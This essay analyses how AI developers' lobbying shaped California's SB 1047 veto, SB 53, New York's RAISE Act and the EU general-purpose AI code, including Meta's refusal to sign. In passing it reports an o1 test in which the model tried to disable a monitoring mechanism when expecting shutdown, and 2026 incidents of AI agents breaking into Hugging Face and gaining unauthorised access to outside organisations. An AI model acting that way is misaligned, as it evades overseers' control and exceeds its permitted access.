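# How Divisions Among AI Developers Shaped the Frontier AI Laws of 2025

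## Frontier AI laws and the defeat of California's SB 1047 in 2024

A frontier AI law is a statute aimed at the few companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Legislators who write such laws worry mostly about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid. California and New York enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, and the European Union issued a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI the same year. The two American laws are transparency laws, which require developers to disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but do not prescribe their safety practices. A more demanding California bill, Senate Bill 1047, failed in 2024 and is the natural baseline for judging what came later.

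Most of the companies involved are Californian. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, let anyone download and modify its Llama models, so it had a particular stake in any rule about what happens to a model after release. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz fund many of the younger firms and lobbied on their own behalf. Trade associations lobbied too, and their positions may differ from those of individual members. Safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, promoted the bills. The governors, Gavin Newsom in California and Kathy Hochul in New York, could veto bills passed by their legislatures.

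Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice, which they delivered in June 2025. New York's legislature passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, the same month. In July 2025 the US Senate struck a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, the EU published its code, and Meta refused to sign it. Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025. The announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025) included a statement from the three academics who had led the advisory group. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. During 2026 Illinois legislators took up mandatory audits again, and investors and AI executives funded a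 super PAC that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PAC spending on AI continued into the November midterms.

### Thresholds, audits and vetoes

California legislators have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models a law covers. The state's present law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach that threshold. Compute is attractive as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows for certain what the model will be able to do. But it is only a proxy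 for danger, and a small model trained on the wrong data could be more dangerous than a large one.

California's 2025 law adds a test of company size, placing heavier duties on each "large frontier developer". In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes this as a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its models. Several developers had voluntarily written one before any state required it. Without a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows the law or its own framework, the public must rely mostly on the company's own claims.

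After a bill passes both houses of the California Legislature, the governor can sign or veto it. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not done so for more than four decades, so a veto is final in practice. Lobbyists who fail to stop a bill in the Legislature can still try to persuade the governor to veto it.

### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors, the outside groups that promoted it in Sacramento, were the two safety groups already named and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered some fine-tuned versions of those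 models, if the further training cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency was to reset the compute thresholds by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for dangers and respond to them. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the state Attorney General the full text on request. It also had to be able to shut down the training run, the model, and every copy under its control. The limit to copies under its control mattered for open models, because it excluded copies that other people had downloaded and were running elsewhere.

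SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The definition included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

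SB 1047 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm. Under a pure transparency law, a company can describe a serious risk and still release the model, as long as its own framework permits it.

Besides the prohibition, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation if they told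 the state about dangers.

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. The maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, and ten times as much for a billion-dollar training run. These penalties would have applied only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an order.

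### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly voted. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that weapons risks are a national security matter, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. He warned that engineers and firms would leave California. OpenAI said it supported the bill's aim of safe development and pointed to federal bills it had endorsed. It accepted state legislation on deepfakes and bias in hiring. Its position was weak because Congress had no comparable statute close to passage, so leaving the matter to the federal government meant relying, for the time being, on voluntary commitments and an executive order.

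Meta raised a different objection, that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models because they would fear being held responsible for how others used them. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, made this argument in a June letter quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports that Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said the company shared Wiener's goals but that this was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

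Investors and founders criticized the bill more bluntly. Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, warned on a podcast that it would set a precedent for other states. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter in which more than 130 founders said the bill could send developers to jail simply for failing to foresee misuse. That claim was wrong, or at best greatly exaggerated. The bill at that stage required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires lying, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have qualified. An analysis published by Brookings treated the jail claim as one of several misrepresentations of the bill.

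The trade associations left little room for compromise. Writing for a coalition, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill and that a national approach was better. On the day of the Assembly vote, the Chamber of Progress published a letter to the governor in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), from a coalition that included NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by over three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. That count gives a start-up the same weight as Google and measures how well each side organised its allies.

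The campaign was unusual because of the part national Democrats played in it. Eight members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on 15 August asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also publicly opposed the bill. OpenAI's letter cited Lofgren and Pelosi.

Researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, supported it in a letter they signed with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Letter to CA state leadership* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation and pointed out that it contained no licensing scheme. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it. Musk, the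 only head of a large AI developer to clearly endorse the bill, wrote on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it (Fortune, 2024).

### Anthropic and the August amendments

Anthropic's position changed as the bill did. On 23 July 2024 the company wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of policing them before any harm occurred. It also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, a proposed agency that would have reviewed developers' certifications and issued safety guidance.

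On 15 August Wiener announced a large set of amendments, which Calvin listed for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, and gave the division's main tasks to an existing agency. They limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. According to the Brookings analysis, this last change probably meant somewhat less rigour in safety and more certainty about what the law required.

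The package also made some requirements stricter. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that the same round of amendments moved the start of mandatory audits from 2028 to 2026, and Calvin noted that the rules for auditors changed from advisory to binding. The amendments also required developers to publish their protocols rather than only file them with the state.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter. Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version the company had asked for. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it. He thought the compliance burden was manageable, but he still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm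 had occurred, the ambiguous role of the auditors, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower rules.

Two passages in that letter are relevant to Anthropic's later choices. On national security, Amodei conceded that the federal government might in theory be the better regulator but doubted that Congress would act in time, directly answering OpenAI's main argument. He also wrote that transparency alone could let companies announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval, so he wanted additional incentives, such as stronger liability for catastrophes.

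Some opponents saw the amendments as a favour to big companies. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that they appeased a couple of leading AI firms and did little for universities and open-source developers. The trade associations had argued that the bill was beyond repair, and the amendments did not change their minds.

The Legislature passed the bill despite the opposition campaign, leaving the decision to Governor Newsom. The Senate had approved an earlier version 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed the amended text on 28 August. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, but the roll call at FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists 48 members in favour. Either figure is short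 of the 54 votes needed to override a veto.

### The veto

In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's threshold based on cost and compute. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law confined to the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted any framework to rest on what he called an empirical trajectory analysis, meaning evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

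The first of these reasons is hard to square with the campaign against the bill. Companies and investors had complained that it would burden small developers, whereas Newsom's objection implied regulating more of them. He also stressed the need for adaptability but did not mention that a state agency could revise the bill's compute thresholds every year from 2027. The second objection is stronger, because the bill's duties applied to a model regardless of how people used it. The bill's supporters answered that a model able to help build a weapon is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

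In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. Although the veto was the result OpenAI wanted, he rejected the company's central argument, that the state should not regulate risks to national security, and said a California-only approach might well be warranted.

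Another possible explanation for the veto is that Newsom wanted to protect California's tech industry. He opened his veto message by noting that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the Chamber of Progress, had predicted a veto, saying that the governor saw the tech industry as a crown jewel of the state's economy. A year later, Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* described the veto simply as siding with the tech companies.

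### The expert working group

In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), published the day of the veto, Newsom pointed to 17 other AI bills he had signed that month and named three people to help the state develop workable guardrails. They were Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, would lead the group that shaped its replacement.

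The group published a draft in March 2025 and a final version on 17 June. Its reviewers came from both camps. Bengio was one; another was Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, who had predicted that SB 1047 would hand the lead in open models to foreign developers, probably Chinese ones. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no side on any bill. They offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", and the practical recommendations come down to a short list:

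- Developers should have to publish information about their data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release and the effects of their models afterwards.
- Outside researchers who test models should have legal protection (a safe harbour), and employees who report dangers should have whistleblower protection.
- Government should set up a system for reporting harmful incidents after release, since even perfect safety rules would not prevent all of them.
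- Thresholds should follow from the purpose of each rule, and officials should be able to change both the numbers and the kind of measure.

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, which the group took to include modelling, simulation and history as well as harms already observed. Much of its argument draws on the history of tobacco and oil companies. Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful and paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled. Oil companies modelled global warming accurately but told the public it was speculative. The group concluded that disclosure is necessary but insufficient, because a company can mislead people even when the facts are available, and that someone independent must check companies' claims. It also cited laboratory findings on AI, including a test in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism 5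 percent of the time when it was led to expect a shutdown.

The group's report gave legislators drafting the next bill support for some parts of SB 1047 but not others. The group only partly supported Newsom's objection to compute thresholds, calling thresholds imperfect but often necessary and listing compute among the usable measures. It also strongly endorsed independent verification, which strengthened the case for audits. But its recommendations omitted nearly everything in SB 1047 that went beyond disclosure and checking, including the ban on releasing dangerous models and the penalties tied to training cost. The report's timing helped make it influential. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Newsom presented the report as California's answer in an announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*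 (2025). By September the Assembly committee was describing SB 53, a much narrower bill than SB 1047, as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law.

### How to tell whether a company changed the result

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended version, which the governor vetoed. The record does not establish that the three companies' opposition caused the veto. The governor and a company could have disliked the same clause for different reasons. A company could also have waited to see which way the bill was going before announcing its position, making its influence look decisive when it was not. Because 150 opponents asked for a veto, the governor's decision is very little evidence of any one opponent's influence.

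Newsom was already warning publicly against overregulation in May 2024, three months before OpenAI sent its letter, so the letter cannot have been the source of his caution, though it may have made a veto easier to defend. Comparing successive versions of the bill gives better evidence of influence, especially when a company has put a specific request in writing. Anthropic asked for the end of the Frontier Model Division on 23 July, the division was removed on 15 August, and Wiener said that his amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Evidence of this kind is rarely stronger, but Wiener had told a Y Combinator audience in July that he was open to dropping the division, and Calvin credited academics and open-source developers as well as industry. Anthropic's letter probably helped, but nobody can show that the division would have survived without it. Several of the company's other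 requests, including those on cloud customers and incident deadlines, were not adopted.

Anthropic had some influence over the text of SB 1047 in 2024 but, as far as anyone can tell, none over its fate, which depended on whoever could block the bill. With Pelosi, eight members of Congress and the state's main business lobby all urging a veto, Newsom would probably have vetoed it even if OpenAI had kept quiet. It is harder to guess whether a full endorsement from Anthropic would have changed his decision. His published reasons help only a little, since a governor chooses which reasons to publish. They become more useful once the same governor has signed a later bill, because readers can compare the two texts to see which provisions he was willing to accept.

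## The EU code of practice and Meta's refusal to sign

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Union already had a law covering the same companies, the AI Act, which had entered into force on 1 August 2024. EU policymakers at first meant the act to regulate only applications of AI, but they added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT launched in 2022, as Bertuzzi recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). American developers that disliked those rules could still try to influence how the EU applied them, and much of the argument in 2025 was about the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how a company can comply.

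### What the Act requires and what the code adds

The model rules apply to every "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning any company, wherever it is based, that offers in the EU a model others can adapt to many uses. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists the basic duties. A provider must document its model and give the information to regulators or to businesses that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

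The Act places heavier duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", the EU's term for the most advanced models. It presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's examples of these risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Because a provider must reduce the risks as well as describe them, the Act is closer to SB 1047 than to the transparency laws that California and New York enacted in 2025.

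The Act gives little detail on how companies should do any of this. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a formal technical standard exists. The code has three chapters, which the European Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter offers practical steps for the copyright policy. The safety and security chapter describes how to manage systemic risks, so it matters only to the few companies with models classed as posing such risks.

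A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would bring. Signatories also sit on a taskforce that discusses how to apply the code. The taskforce is chaired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on AI models. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in other ways, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

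Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires the Commission to take into account any commitments the company made in a code. But a company that signs the code and ignores it can still break the law.

### Drafting and the campaign for delay

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of them. The first draft appeared in November 2024. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), the drafters then planned to write detailed measures with performance indicators, scale them to risk and company size, and give small firms simpler options. They also intended to reflect the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

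The best-documented change came with the third draft, in March 2025. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that assessing and reducing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become "entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe reported in *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

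That change would have saved developers work, but this is weak evidence that any one of them caused it. The code's drafters were taking comments from many sides, so it is harder to trace an edit to one company's request than it was with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047. The underlying duty also survived, since the Commission still counted threats to fundamental rights among the Act's systemic risks in August 2026.

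In early July 2025, a month before the model rules were due to apply, a group of large businesses also publicly asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, counted 44 of them, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, in a post that TipRanks quotes. City AM's article *Meta* puts the number at over 110, perhaps because more firms joined later. ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* lists Google and Meta among the companies that wanted the delay. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that the French developer Mistral wanted it too and that the Commission declined.

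The aircraft makers, engineering firms and banks that Kaplan cited as allies mostly use AI that others have built, so they probably had more to fear from the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI than from its rules on models. In 2026 the EU gave way on the high-risk rules and adopted amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's announcement on enforcement, these postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates for the model rules did not change, so Meta did not get a similar delay for its models.

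### Who signed

The European Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. By 1 August, 26 companies had signed, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's current list has 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the rest are mostly smaller European firms.

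Some companies signed without much enthusiasm. Mistral had just asked for a two-year delay. Google warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, as The Decoder reported in *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI announced early that it would sign, and within weeks it cited the code in a letter to Newsom about California's new bill.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said that other parts of the Act and the code were very harmful to innovation, and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

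Meta refused to sign any part of the code. It was the exception among leading Western developers, though large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing from the list of signatories. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Companies did have strong incentives to sign, but the accusation is hard to reconcile with the fact that Meta declined and continued to operate in Europe.

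### Did the code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan announced Meta's decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes him as saying that the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said he agreed with the businesses asking for a delay that this over-reach would throttle frontier AI in Europe and stunt European companies building on it. He named no clause, so it is unclear which measures he meant.

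The code is voluntary and creates no duties for companies that do not sign, so formally it cannot go beyond the Act. Kaplan's complaint that it does must therefore be about what signatories promise, and on that he was partly right. The complaint is weakest for the transparency chapter, which mostly provides a form for meeting the documentation duty already in the Act.

The copyright chapter gives stronger support to the objection that the code goes beyond the Act. The Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the code adds a commitment to reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected works in its output. A company could reasonably argue that Article 53 does not require this, and xAI made a similar complaint. The safety chapter generally calls for independent outside evaluators, whereas the Act requires companies to evaluate their models but does not require them to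 use outsiders.

A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks means little until someone describes what a good assessment looks like. The code was written to do that, so any useful version would have been more specific than the Act. The code does seem to go past the Act's wording in a few places, but Meta's phrase "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration, at least without a list of the offending measures. If copyright had been Meta's only objection, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later.

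Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainty, though the Commission was offering it as a way to reduce uncertainty. He may have meant that the code's terms were unclear. Signing also gives the AI Office a long list of specific promises to check, while a company that doesn't sign can defend its own methods under the Act's more general language. This helps a company that is confident in its methods, but leaves it less certain about what the AI Office will accept.

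The Act already had rules for open models such as Meta's, so they do not seem to explain the refusal. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from the documentation duties if they publish the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and information about the model's architecture and use. Those providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so Meta could not have used it for its most powerful models, whether or not it signed the code.

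### What refusing could achieve

Meta refused to sign the code after the text was finished. The code then needed only the endorsement of the Commission and the member states, which they gave by 1 August. Meta's refusal therefore did not change the text, though its comments during the drafting may have. The EU had passed its law the year before, so it was too late to lobby for a veto, and the law's duties applied to Meta from 2 August 2025 whether or not it signed the code.

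If Google and Meta each release a model with systemic risk in the EU, both must assess whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Google can follow the steps in the safety chapter, and any questions from the AI Office will be about whether Google did what it had promised. Meta can use different tests, but it must convince the AI Office first that those tests are good enough and then that it carried them out properly.

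The code is likely to influence that judgment as well. The Commission said the code would be the benchmark for showing compliance, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a year later the office assumed companies had either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in some other way. If he is right, the office expected Meta to meet the code's standard even though it had not signed.

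Both companies face the same maximum fine, which WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.31 billion, according to PPC Land (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $225 billion and its maximum fine roughly $6.8 billion. Google, unlike Meta, could ask the Commission to count its commitments in its favour. The size of any reduction can't be predicted, because the Act contains no fixed discount and the Commission must also weigh the gravity and duration of the offence.

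According to press reports in 2025, signatories could expect less scrutiny, while other companies would face more inspections. Meta accepted that risk and gained some flexibility, especially on copyright. It also stated its opposition publicly while Washington was attacking EU technology rules. Meta could easily reverse its decision, since the Commission has set no deadline for signing.

### Enforcement from August 2026

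The Commission could not punish anyone under the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had given the AI Omnibus its final approval on 29 June, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). The Omnibus amendments did not affect the Commission's powers over these models, and the European Commission's updated text of *Article 101*, which incorporates the amendments, keeps the 3 percent ceiling on fines.

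Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as Agence Europe explained in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. This later deadline applies to Meta's older Llama models but not to the Muse models, which the company began releasing in April 2026.

The AI Office had been holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers since 2025 and planned to keep using them as its first resort. If they fail, it can demand information or access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, impose a fine, or have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission sets this out in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

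The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August 2026. Virkkunen described them two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

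A company that ignores such a request gets a second one and can be fined for ignoring that too. Many developers had been slow with the training data summaries, a problem that Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had reported months earlier, when the Commission could do little about it.

Virkkunen said that not every provider had received the safety questions, because her staff had already been in close contact with some of them. This suggests that talking to the AI Office did more than signing the code to spare a company a formal request. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Meta, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they were among them.

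In October, Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, as companies that had received requests from the AI Office about incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

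Signing the code clearly did not protect them. This does not show that Meta was better off not signing, because the requests followed specific incidents and Meta had no comparable one. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers what happened, as Constantin notes in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026).

The enforcement risk for a non-signatory depends on the AI Office's resources. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but by October critics in Brussels were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

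A team of that size can check a company against a familiar code fairly quickly, but assessing one company's own methods from scratch takes longer. The office might respond by pressing Meta harder or by leaving it until later. Politics could also hold the Commission back. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

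### Meta's position in late 2026

Meta has since signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. Markus Reinisch, its vice-president for public policy in Europe, announced the decision on 28 July 2026 in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026). The European Commission (2026) lists Meta among about 190 organisations that had signed by the end of the month. This code helps companies comply with Article 50 of the Act, which concerns deepfakes and other synthetic media. It does not cover how companies document their models or manage systemic risk.

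The July announcement therefore did not reverse Meta's 2025 refusal, and the company is still not listed as a signatory to the general-purpose code. The announcement does suggest that Meta has no objection in principle to voluntary codes written under the AI Act. Reinisch pointed out that the company had been working on labels since February 2024, so this code covered something it was already doing. Even so, he warned against overwhelming people with labels and adding to the regulatory burden.

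Meta's models have changed more than its position on the code. Meta released the first Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. In September it had not decided whether to publish the weights of a later version, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It was also undecided about Muse Wonder, its most capable model when it was released in October. In *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026), Constantin suggests that this choice will determine Meta's obligations under the Act.

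The open-source exemption can cover a small model, but not one in the systemic-risk class. Meta says that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, and a model that good almost certainly falls in that class. If Meta offers Muse Wonder in the EU, it will owe the full set of duties whether or not it publishes the weights.

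## How California's SB 53 was narrowed before it passed

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, began as a much smaller bill than SB 1047. When the California Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025, it had only two parts. One protected employees of large AI developers who reported catastrophic dangers. The other set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. SB 1047 had included both, and neither would have cost a developer much.

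The early bill covered companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. As of April, the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition to it. The committee's staff explained the need for CalCompute by quoting a newspaper report that Meta wanted to acquire 350,000 specialised AI chips while one Stanford research group had 68. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that senators wanted to regulate frontier models, because the bill did not yet require companies to address those models' risks.

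### Transparency duties and audits in July

Wiener waited for the governor's working group to finish its report. In July he announced that he was "expanding my AI bill into a broader effort to boost transparency", as quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. His amendments of 8 July required developers to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The amendments also replaced the $100 million cost test with a threshold of 10^26 operations and allowed the Attorney General, starting in 2027, to revise the definition of a covered developer, but they left the penalty amount blank.

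Eight days later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made the bill stricter with Wiener's agreement. Developers would have to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model dangerous, and disclose when a model crossed one. They would also have to say whether they could shut a model down, an ability SB 1047 would have required. The committee lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare start-ups. According to the committee's analysis, that figure came from a transparency proposal Anthropic had published the week before.

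The committee's most important addition was an annual third-party audit, starting in 2030. The committee argued in its analysis that the public should not rely on developers to assess themselves, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. The delay was meant to give the market for AI auditors four years to grow. The audit was limited in scope. Auditors would have determined whether a company had substantially complied with its own protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to judge compliance, but not whether the model was safe. The Attorney General would have received a summary. The tech industry still objected to the stricter bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

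### The September amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 29 August with amendments that weakened it, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The Assembly rewrote more of it on the floor on 5 September, about a week before the final votes. These changes were so substantial that the bill went back to Bauer-Kahan's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for another hearing on 11 September. The table compares the text the committee approved in July with the text it got back, based on the committee's analyses.

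| Provision | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million a year | $500 million a year, counting affiliates |
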